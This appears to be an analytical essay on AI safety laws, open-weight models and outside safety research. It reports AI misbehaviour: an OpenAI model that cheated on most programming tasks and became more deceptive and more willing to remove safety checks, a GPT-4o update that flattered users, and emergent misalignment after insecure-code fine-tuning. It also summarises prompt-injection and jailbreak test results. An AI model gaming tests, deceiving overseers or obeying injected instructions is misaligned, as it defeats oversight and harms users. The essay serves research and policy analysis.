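Few AI companies are likely to turn down revenue to avoid SB 53. The French rules act like a tax that grows with a firm's wage bill, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to write and follow documents. The highest of the New York estimates above, $283,000, equals about five hours of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

Training compute is easier to hold down than revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that legislators can define training compute in several ways. They may or may not count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or the compute used in a failed training run that the developer had to restart. These choices make it easier for companies to keep a model just under a threshold, and regulators may respond with audits that take up both sides'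 time without making anything safer.

The rules for counting compute could also discourage safety work directly. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) urges legislators to avoid this. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP and then considers filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. If the filter's compute counts and adds 1%, the total passes 10^26 and the model comes under the American laws, which the developer could avoid by skipping the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that needed less than 1% of the training compute, so only a developer very close to the threshold would face this choice. Legislators could remove the problem by not counting compute spent on safety.

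For a developer of open models, liability may be a bigger worry than paperwork. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, says exemptions for low-compute models create a "regulatory cliff", past which a developer could be liable for what strangers do with its model and have no clear way to comply. This is a reasonable objection to SB 1047, which extended the original developer's duty of care to most altered copies. It is a much weaker objection to SB 53, which contains no such duty and which Newsom signed a month after the commentary appeared.

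### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Economists have measured the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in detail. It has restricted how companies use personal data since May 2018. It applies to anyone who processes the data of people in the EU, from Google to a student with a single app.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. When GDPR took effect, over a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so many of the missing apps would have found users.

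Because the law covers almost every app, Janßen and colleagues had few unaffected apps to compare with, and other changes in 2018 may explain part of the drop. Their survey of 650 German developers suggests that the law caused some of it. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Investment fell as well. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. After GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by 30.3% for companies up to three years old, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The comparison with the United States makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, although other changes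 in Europe at the same time could still distort the result.

A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated the investors by location. Deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%, while deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by a European partner. This suggests that uncertainty about an unfamiliar law mattered as well as the cost of obeying it.

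GDPR also helped the largest companies for a time. *Privacy and Market Concentration* covers the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

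These studies are weak evidence against AI laws that exempt small developers. Many apps left Google's store because complying with GDPR would have cost more than they earned, but exempt developers have no compliance costs. Among the German developers who relied on advertising, 38% also said they earned less under GDPR, but AI safety laws don't restrict advertising or the sale of data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review that covers the costs of GDPR, concludes that uniform duties burden small firms most. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as SB 53 does.

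The EU AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models are more like GDPR, because they apply to small companies too. But the Act exempts open-source providers from much of the paperwork, which makes releasing a model openly slightly cheaper for them.

AI safety rules may resemble GDPR more in the uncertainty they create for startups than in the costs they impose. Jia and colleagues note that many startups waited to see how the large platforms would comply with GDPR, and that some platforms announced their plans only around the day it took effect. A startup that builds on another developer's model weights is in a similar position, because that developer may respond to a law by changing its licence or withdrawing from a region.

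### Why companies say they withhold weights

Meta once promoted open models as a way to "control our own destiny". By August 2025 it had delayed the release of Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models private. AI Frontiers reports that Meta cited "novel safety concerns". That same month, OpenAI released its first open-weight model in half a decade, partly because the model was less capable than its best closed ones. It released GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. Neither company gave a safety law as its reason.

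Meta did blame regulation when it declined to release an advanced model in the EU. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes the decision as a response to regulatory uncertainty in Europe, where the AI Act was shaping policy. Of these cases, this one supports the critics most clearly, but "regulatory uncertainty" could also cover other European rules, including GDPR. Withholding a model only from the EU also differs from keeping its weights private everywhere, because researchers elsewhere can still examine it.

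A company's stated reason is poor evidence of its motive, because citing safety sounds more responsible than citing profit, and blaming a law puts pressure on legislators to change it. Meta also had a commercial reason to keep its best models private, since publishing a model's weights lets competitors sell access to it. It still signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, so its support for open models in general doesn't show whether it will release its best one.

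Laws could also affect these decisions without any company saying so. Executives who expect a duty of care like SB 1047's might stop planning open releases years before such a law passes, and describe the change as caution. Only internal documents or interviews could show whether the reason was the expected law, ordinary caution or commercial interest.

### Predictions about SB 1047

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would cripple academic work on AI. She argued that universities depend on open models, and that developers would be reluctant to share or build on them if the law made the original developer responsible for misuse and required a way to shut models down. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that other critics said the bill would cover many models besides the most advanced as computing costs fell. Legislators responded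 to this objection by adding the $100 million cost test.

Nobody can check these predictions directly because Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a poor test of them because it dropped both provisions that Li feared. Even if academic research has continued as before, her warning about the earlier bill could still have been right.

During SB 53's first year, open models' share of the text processed on Vercel more than tripled between April and August 2026. This counts against any claim that SB 53 quickly cut off the supply of open models, but it is weak evidence about safety research, because most people who run a model are not studying its safety. Many of the leading open models also come from Chinese companies, which may pay less attention to Californian law when they decide what to publish.

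SB 53 may even help outside researchers. It sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. How much this helps will depend on the cluster's size and who may use it.

### Barriers that safety laws did not create

Computing power is expensive with or without a safety law. The Future Society estimates that building a model at 10^24 FLOP costs about €61 million, over 70 times the cost of compliance. In December 2023, before any of the four laws existed, the group counted only six private companies with models that large. Prices have changed since then, but repealing a reporting duty would have done little to help another company afford one.

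Most safety researchers don't need to train a large model from scratch, because they can study an existing one. If its weights are public, they mainly need enough hardware to run it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers study a system close to the best available.

Researchers need the developer's permission to study a closed model, even if that only means having an account. The developer can monitor what they type, prevent them from fine-tuning the model and suspend them. These powers help it stop criminals, but researchers testing safeguards have to send many of the same requests, such as asking how to make a nerve agent, which makes the two groups hard for the developer to tell apart.

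*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that AI companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforce them, make some researchers afraid that they will have their accounts suspended or be sued if they test a model or publish the results. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but the paper considers these inadequate, partly because the companies control them. It proposes that developers promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith.

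A company can also limit what its model will do for researchers. In the op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Xu and a co-author accuse Anthropic of reducing its most advanced model's capability when customers use it to improve other companies' models. They treat this as an attack on competition. If Anthropic does this, it could also hinder people who want Claude's help making an open model safer, unless it exempts that work.

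Safety laws do little about these private restrictions. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but not an outside researcher whose account the company has closed. Laws could also make the problem worse, because a company with a legal duty to reduce misuse has more reason to suspend anyone who sends suspicious requests. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models might have that effect. Legislators could prevent it by protecting good-faith testing in the same law.

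### How a study could measure the effect on safety research

The studies of France and GDPR measure jobs, patents, apps, investment deals and website suppliers, but not AI safety research, so they cannot settle whether AI safety laws reduce that research. A direct test would follow individual models. Comparing countries would miss much of the effect, because researchers anywhere can use published weights.

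The EU's line at 10^25 FLOP suits such a test better than the American one at 10^26, since more models have crossed it and the duties beyond it are heavier. For each model, economists would record whether the developer published the weights and how long it waited. They would also count the safety studies that outside groups completed in the following year. They could then compare models above and below the line, before and after the duties began:

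effect of the law = change above the line − change below the line

Suppose the share of models with public weights fell from 40% to 25% above the line and from 70% to 65% below it. Those are falls of 15 and 5 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the law is a 10-point fall. The subtraction removes trends that affect both groups equally, such as a general shift towards closed models, but not trends that affect only the most capable models, which companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep private. Comparing only models fairly close to the line would reduce that problem.

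Developers may also deliberately train models just below the line, which would blur the distinction between the two groups. The economists should therefore first check for an unusual cluster of models there, as Garicano and colleagues did for French firms. A cluster would also be evidence that the law changes what companies build.

A survey could then help explain the numbers by asking researchers which safety projects they had abandoned in the past two years and the main reason for each, such as the price of computing, a company's terms of service, the lack of public weights or a lawyer's advice about a safety law. The survey should include people who have left the field. Janßen and colleagues heard only from app developers still in business, and probably underestimated GDPR's effect as a result.

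## How much safety research needs open weights?

Researchers can do much AI safety work just by sending a model questions or fine-tuning it through the developer's interface. They need the weights, or something close to them, to find out why a model misbehaves, and the training data to find out where it learned the behavior. Developers could give outsiders most of this access without publishing anything, but so far they have given it to few people, often for only a few days. Open weights therefore matter most for research on how models work internally and for independent checks on what the large laboratories report.

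### What each level of access permits

AI auditors borrow their terms for levels of access from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), "black-box" access means sending inputs and studying the outputs, "white-box" access includes the weights, and "grey-box" access covers everything in between. Access to information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data, is a separate category called "outside-the-box" access.

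The table below splits access into finer levels and lists, for each one, research that needs no more than that level of access. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Research that needs no more than this |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read the answers | Finding jailbreaks, measuring bias, basic tests for dangerous capabilities |
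| Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | Train a hosted copy on chosen examples, within the developer's rules | Studying how new training changes behaviour |
| Reading activations | See how the model represents an input | Looking for internal signs of deception or hidden knowledge |
| Full weights | Change activations or weights, train by any method, keep a copy | Testing what causes a behaviour, measuring how easily safeguards come off |
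| Weights and training data | Search the training text, retrain with parts left out | Tracing a behaviour to its source |

Queries can miss a great deal. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, nobody can try every possible input, so the result depends on which prompts an evaluator thinks of. Fine-tuning a model or examining its activations can reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not, but it also reveals more of the developer's secrets. Someone who can see the probability a model gives to each possible next word may be able to work out the model's size and design.

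Research that uses a model's weights doesn't always require a copy of them. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers, run any experiment the researcher sends and return the results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this "de facto white-box" access. Most of the research in the table could therefore be done on a closed model if the developer agrees.

### One finding from discovery to repair

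In 2025 Jan Betley, of the small research group Truthful AI, and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The group named this "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code that the user had requested for teaching had the same effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which is closed, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from China.

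Outsiders could make this discovery through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. The open model added evidence that the problem was not peculiar to OpenAI's training.

A team at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen and tested whether each one affected the model's behaviour, using a method called steering:

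steered activation = original activation + strength × feature direction

A positive strength amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. One feature, which the team called the "toxic persona", responded most to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, while suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the team changed the feature and the behaviour followed. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code strengthened the malicious ones, since such characters would plausibly write bad code.

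The team also found that fine-tuning the misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and that a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Outsiders can test this repair through OpenAI's interface, but they can't check the explanation on GPT-4o itself because that requires access to the model's activations.

Small open models allowed a separate test of the explanation. Wang and colleagues describe two studies that appeared at about the same time as their own. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while still writing coherently. Soligo and colleagues, working with a similar model, found a single direction in its activations that made a normal model misaligned when they added it and made misaligned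 models less so when they removed it. Both teams used different methods and models from OpenAI's and reached much the same conclusion.

The repairs have turned out to be less complete than they looked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, worked mainly through OpenAI's interface and retested three of them:

- mixing harmless examples in with the harmful ones
- training on harmless examples afterwards
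- "inoculation prompting", which adds a statement to the harmful examples that the bad behaviour is allowed, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its general character

All three worked on the standard test questions, but the misalignment returned when a question resembled the harmful training data. After training on a mix with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions, but it did so 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not fully remove the misalignment.

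Dubiński and colleagues say that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training. They could not experiment on that training, so they imitated parts of it on other models. Misalignment became rarer as the imitation got closer, but did not disappear. Outsiders can question Claude to test whether certain cues make it misaligned too, but they would have to guess the cues because they cannot see the examples Anthropic trained it on.

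Open weights mattered less in this history than their supporters might expect. Betley's discovery, OpenAI's explanation and most of the tests of the repairs would probably exist without them. But there would be much less independent evidence for OpenAI's explanation, and outsiders would know less about whether other companies' models have the same fault. OpenAI also chose to sell fine-tuning and to publish research on its own model's activations. If it had done neither, outsiders could have studied the problem only in open models.

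### Research that needs the weights or the training data

Later work on emergent misalignment shows why researchers want more than a model's answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, which gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. The study also measures how likely each model was to produce a fixed bad answer compared with a fixed good one, before and after fine-tuning. In a validation set of ten pairs, nine shifted towards the bad answer in all three models. This measure can reveal a change in a model that still gives the good answer most of the time, but researchers need access to the probabilities behind the answers to use it.

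*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether the malicious persona exists before the harmful fine-tuning or only appears afterwards. It extracts the persona from the model before that fine-tuning, then compares the effect of changing it with the effect of an equally large random change. If random changes worked just as well, the persona would not explain the misalignment. Researchers can run many such comparisons on a downloaded model without asking anyone's permission.

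Small organisations do some of this work. Among other examples of safety research on DeepSeek R1, Casper and colleagues cite research by Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally. Critics of safety laws fear losing this kind of contribution.

It is less certain how much safer such research makes AI. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to handle failures that ordinary testing misses, such as a model that deceives its developers. Wang and colleagues also concede that their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the model produced it often. A law that reduced access to weights would hinder this research, but nobody yet knows how much safety would be lost.

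Some questions can't be answered even with the weights. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The cause may be a large amount of formal Nigerian English in its training text, but outsiders without that text can only guess, and they would have the same problem explaining a more dangerous behavior.

The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their training data. OLMoTrace, a tool that Barez and colleagues cover, finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in that data. A match proves that the model was trained on the passage, but not that the passage caused the answer. To show causation, researchers have to estimate how the model would have behaved without the passage, most directly by retraining the model with some of the data left out. The summary of training data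 that the EU requires developers to publish would not be enough for either method.

Safeguards are also hard to compare when information about training data is missing. Some researchers removed dangerous biology from a model's training text and found that the model knew much less about it, while others found that filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say the difference is hard to explain because developers often don't publish how much text they removed. A developer could publish that figure without releasing any weights.

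### Who publishes safety research

Universities publish more safety papers than the large AI companies, but the companies' papers are cited more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Six leading American universities contributed to 795 of them and five companies to 383. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The count leaves out small groups such as Truthful AI, government institutes and every Chinese laboratory, so it understates how many kinds of organisation do safety research.

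The companies may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of public AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Perhaps the company wanted to keep its findings from competitors. If the decline continues, outsiders will depend more on models they can study themselves.

The topics of safety research have changed too. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking models, defending them and limiting their abilities rose from 18% to 60%. Research on understanding models is the most likely to need activations or weights, so a smaller share of the field may now depend on them. But the total number of papers may have grown, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. Some research on attacks and defenses, such as testing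 whether fine-tuning removes a safeguard, also needs weights.

Neither count records which models the papers used, and no known count does. A useful count would record the least access each study needed. Many researchers choose open models because they are cheap or convenient, so a tally of models used would make those studies look dependent on open weights.

### Do findings on open models apply to the largest ones?

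A small model may lack the abilities researchers most want to study. Testing whether a model hides its skill at cyberattacks makes little sense if the model has none. Casper and colleagues note that no reliable theory yet predicts which abilities will emerge in the most advanced models, so a clean result on a small model is weak evidence about a much larger one.

Emergent misalignment has transferred fairly well between open and closed models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open Qwen models, with 235 billion and 397 billion parameters. All four models became less aligned. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning changed all of the GPT models' weights but trained only a small set of added weights for the Qwen models. Still, the effect has now appeared in both open and closed models, and in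 models from 0.5 billion to 397 billion parameters.

Some findings don't carry over from one kind of training to another. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of OpenAI's models that had never received safety training. These became about as misaligned as the normal versions after ordinary fine-tuning, but much more misaligned than the normal versions after reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. A university group that tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have missed this difference.

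Outsiders can't replicate some studies even with good open models. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family learned during training to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. Outsiders can try something similar on an open model, but if they get a different result, they can't tell whether OpenAI's finding was wrong or the two models differ.

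Hardware limits what outsiders can do with the largest open models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. One with 397 billion takes up 794 gigabytes and needs at least ten such chips, not counting the extra memory needed to run it. The Qwen experiments above used Tinker, an online fine-tuning service, so the researchers did not have to own that hardware. A company other than the developer can offer such a service only because the weights are public.

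The best open models are now close enough to the closed ones for many purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that they were about a year behind. Newer Epoch AI figures reported by TechCentral.ie put the gap at about four months. If a law stopped companies from publishing new weights, researchers would still have the old ones, so the damage to their work would be small at first and would grow as closed models moved further ahead.

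### Supervised access to closed models

Developers already give outside researchers access to closed models, mostly through programmes that make ordinary use cheaper. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes open to academic or non-profit researchers in September 2026, six of them run by AI laboratories. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program both grant credits, and other schemes offer free or discounted accounts. Anthropic has announced 10,000 such accounts for scientific research groups. Neither credits nor accounts let researchers read a model's activations. The American government's NAIRR pilot instead grants computing time, which researchers could use to study an open model.

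Five of the ten programmes accept only certain types of institution, which could exclude an independent researcher. Six don't say how long access lasts. For at least eight, Lavinda could not tell from the published terms whether a researcher could start the intended work without further approval from an employer. Her own university had not decided 18 days after she asked permission to use a free workspace with 25 accounts, though this is a single case that she reported herself. She used AI models to classify the programmes' terms, and two separate passes disagreed on some of the less clear-cut questions.

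A few organisations get much deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, some of which test models before release. The developer decides who gets access, what they may see and how long they have. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for these models considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tests because they have no time to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

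Developers have reason to be careful about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and visits to the company's offices. Software that lets outsiders analyse a model without seeing its weights would help too, but it is still too slow and cumbersome for large models.

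Supervised access is the better option for testing a new model before release, because the developer can still delay the release if evaluators find something dangerous. By the time outsiders find a fault in published weights, other people already have copies. Supervised access works less well for long-term research. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication. A company can also retire a model, after which nobody outside can repeat an experiment on it. Researchers who have downloaded a model can repeat their experiments for as long as they keep the file, though people who would misuse the model can keep it too.

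### Why a repair does not spread like a software patch

Supporters of open weights compare them to open-source software, and Nobel and colleagues accept part of the comparison. Open models let far more people look for faults, and what those people learn can help other developers. The comparison is weaker for repairing the faults.

A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can usually trace it to particular lines of code and submit a correction. The project's maintainers can read the change, test it and add it to the version that everyone uses. Intel and AMD regularly contribute this way. A model's weights, by contrast, are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, so an outsider can fine-tune a fault away but can't be sure what else has changed. After repairs for emergent misalignment, for example, models that had passed the standard tests still misbehaved when a question contained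 the right cue. Nobel and colleagues conclude that people who use an open model may have to ask the original developer to fix a serious fault, much as they would with a closed one.

Even a good fix for an open-weight model may not reach the people who need it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers, so users did not have to do anything. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but that would not change existing copies.

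The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that updates to open weights work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI publishes open models itself.

Old copies of software also stay in use for years, so the difference is partly one of degree. But many programs update automatically, and installing a patch usually takes little work. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its own records would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the corrected version. The new fine-tuning might undo the correction, because training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

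Research on open weights can do more for future models than for the copies already in use. When a university finds a fault in an open model, developers can change how they train the next one, whether or not they publish its weights.

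## Are open-weight models safer than closed ones when released?

Most open-weight models have done worse than the best closed ones in safety tests of models as their developers release them. They refuse fewer dangerous requests, and outsiders can more easily trick them into acting against the person using them. But some closed models do worse than some open ones, and much of the gap in refusals comes from filters on the closed developers' servers. None of the tests isolates the effect of publishing the weights.

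### Government tests of Chinese models

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tested them as agents, which use tools such as email to complete tasks on their own. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on the American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware, all inside a simulation. CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with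 8% for the American models.

These figures compare Chinese developers with American ones. The four American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the figures don't compare open models with closed ones.

A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better, which shows that open-weight models don't have to be easy to hijack. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

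GLM-5.2's record on misuse was mixed. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and didn't sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

CAISI's reports on other Chinese models mostly measure ability. CAISI (2025) covered the skills and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Neither report gives jailbreak or hijacking rates.

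The evidence on Kimi K3's safeguards covers only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that they did not stop the model from attempting any of the attacks in the tests. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. But in 41 tasks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability.

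A model can fail to give harmful help because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough to provide it. Kimi K3's limits came from a lack of ability, so they offer less protection with each more capable release.

### The model and the service around it

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it left the closed models' filters on because the public gets those models with filters. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without extra filters, as anyone hosting a copy could. This fairly compares what people can obtain, but it is a poor test of which company trained the better-behaved model.

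*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the filters matter. The researchers collected 430 software vulnerabilities and made three requests about each: to explain the flaw, to demonstrate it, and to write a working exploit. They counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Demonstrations fall in between, so three security experts rated how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving one.

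Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro and GLM 5.3, each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. They succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in one score:

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

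A model that accepts every request scores 0, and so does one that refuses every request. A crude rule of accepting requests for explanations and refusing all others would score 0.733, slightly more than the 0.724 scored by the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The closed models' advantage therefore came from refusing whole categories of request, and there was little sign that they could tell a dangerous demonstration from a harmless one.

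Few of these refusals came from the models themselves. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's content filter or from a switch to another model after the filter was triggered. The test therefore provides little evidence of how Claude or GPT would behave if someone published their weights. All ten of MiMo's refusals also came from a filter, run by the company that hosted the model for the test. Any host can add a filter to an open model, but someone running a private copy can leave it out.

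### Differences between developers

Filters are a weaker explanation when the user is the victim, because the user has good reason to keep them on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Participants did not know which of the 13 models they were attacking.

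The models most and least resistant to attack were both closed. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open-weight Kimi K2 was in between at 4.8%. Kimi K2 could not be tested on the scenarios that required reading a screen. Gemini did especially badly on those, but it would have ranked last even without them.

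The organisers then reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model. These succeeded 53% of the time against the open Qwen3 VL, 51% against Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. As a group, open models still resisted attacks less well than the Claude and GPT models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on the model family and how its developer trained it than on how capable the model is. Some co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but participants couldn't see the models' names, which made it harder for them to favour any developer.

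Small closed models can be especially vulnerable to hijacking. In *INFUSE* (2026), another hijacking test, attacks succeeded most often against two small closed models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (41.9%) and GPT-4o-mini (33.8%). They succeeded 20.9% of the time against the open Qwen2.5-14B and 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, which is also small and closed.

Open models differ from one another just as widely. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tried to jailbreak eight of them, first with single messages and then over longer conversations.

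| Model | Developer's country | Success with one message | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 1B | United States | 15% | 26% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | United States | 6% | 40% |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7% | 48% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | United States | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18% | 80% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | China | 13% | 86% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 17% | 87% |
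| Mistral Large 2 | France | 22% | 93% |

Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 71% of the time on average against the three Chinese models and 52% against the four American ones. That 19-point gap is much smaller than the 61-point gap between Gemma and Llama, which are both American, so country is a poor guide to how well a particular model resists these attacks. Country matters more for censorship. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% when it was asked in English.

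The rates in the table are rough. Chang and colleagues work for Cisco, which sells protection against such attacks, and they used an AI model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. Gemma's good result may partly reflect its size, since a model with only 1 billion parameters may struggle to give useful answers to harmful requests. Age could also matter, since Mistral's model dates from July 2024, about a year before gpt-oss.

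### Open and closed models from one company

Comparing an open and a closed model from the same company removes differences in staff, budget and country, and OpenAI provides the best pair. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b substantially less safe as an agent than every closed model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The open model carried out harmful requests in 70.0% of direct attacks, where the user asks for the harm, and in 32.8% of indirect ones, where the instructions are hidden in other material. It resisted most requests for plainly illegal content, but often complied with requests to steal passwords or weaken access controls when they looked like routine work.

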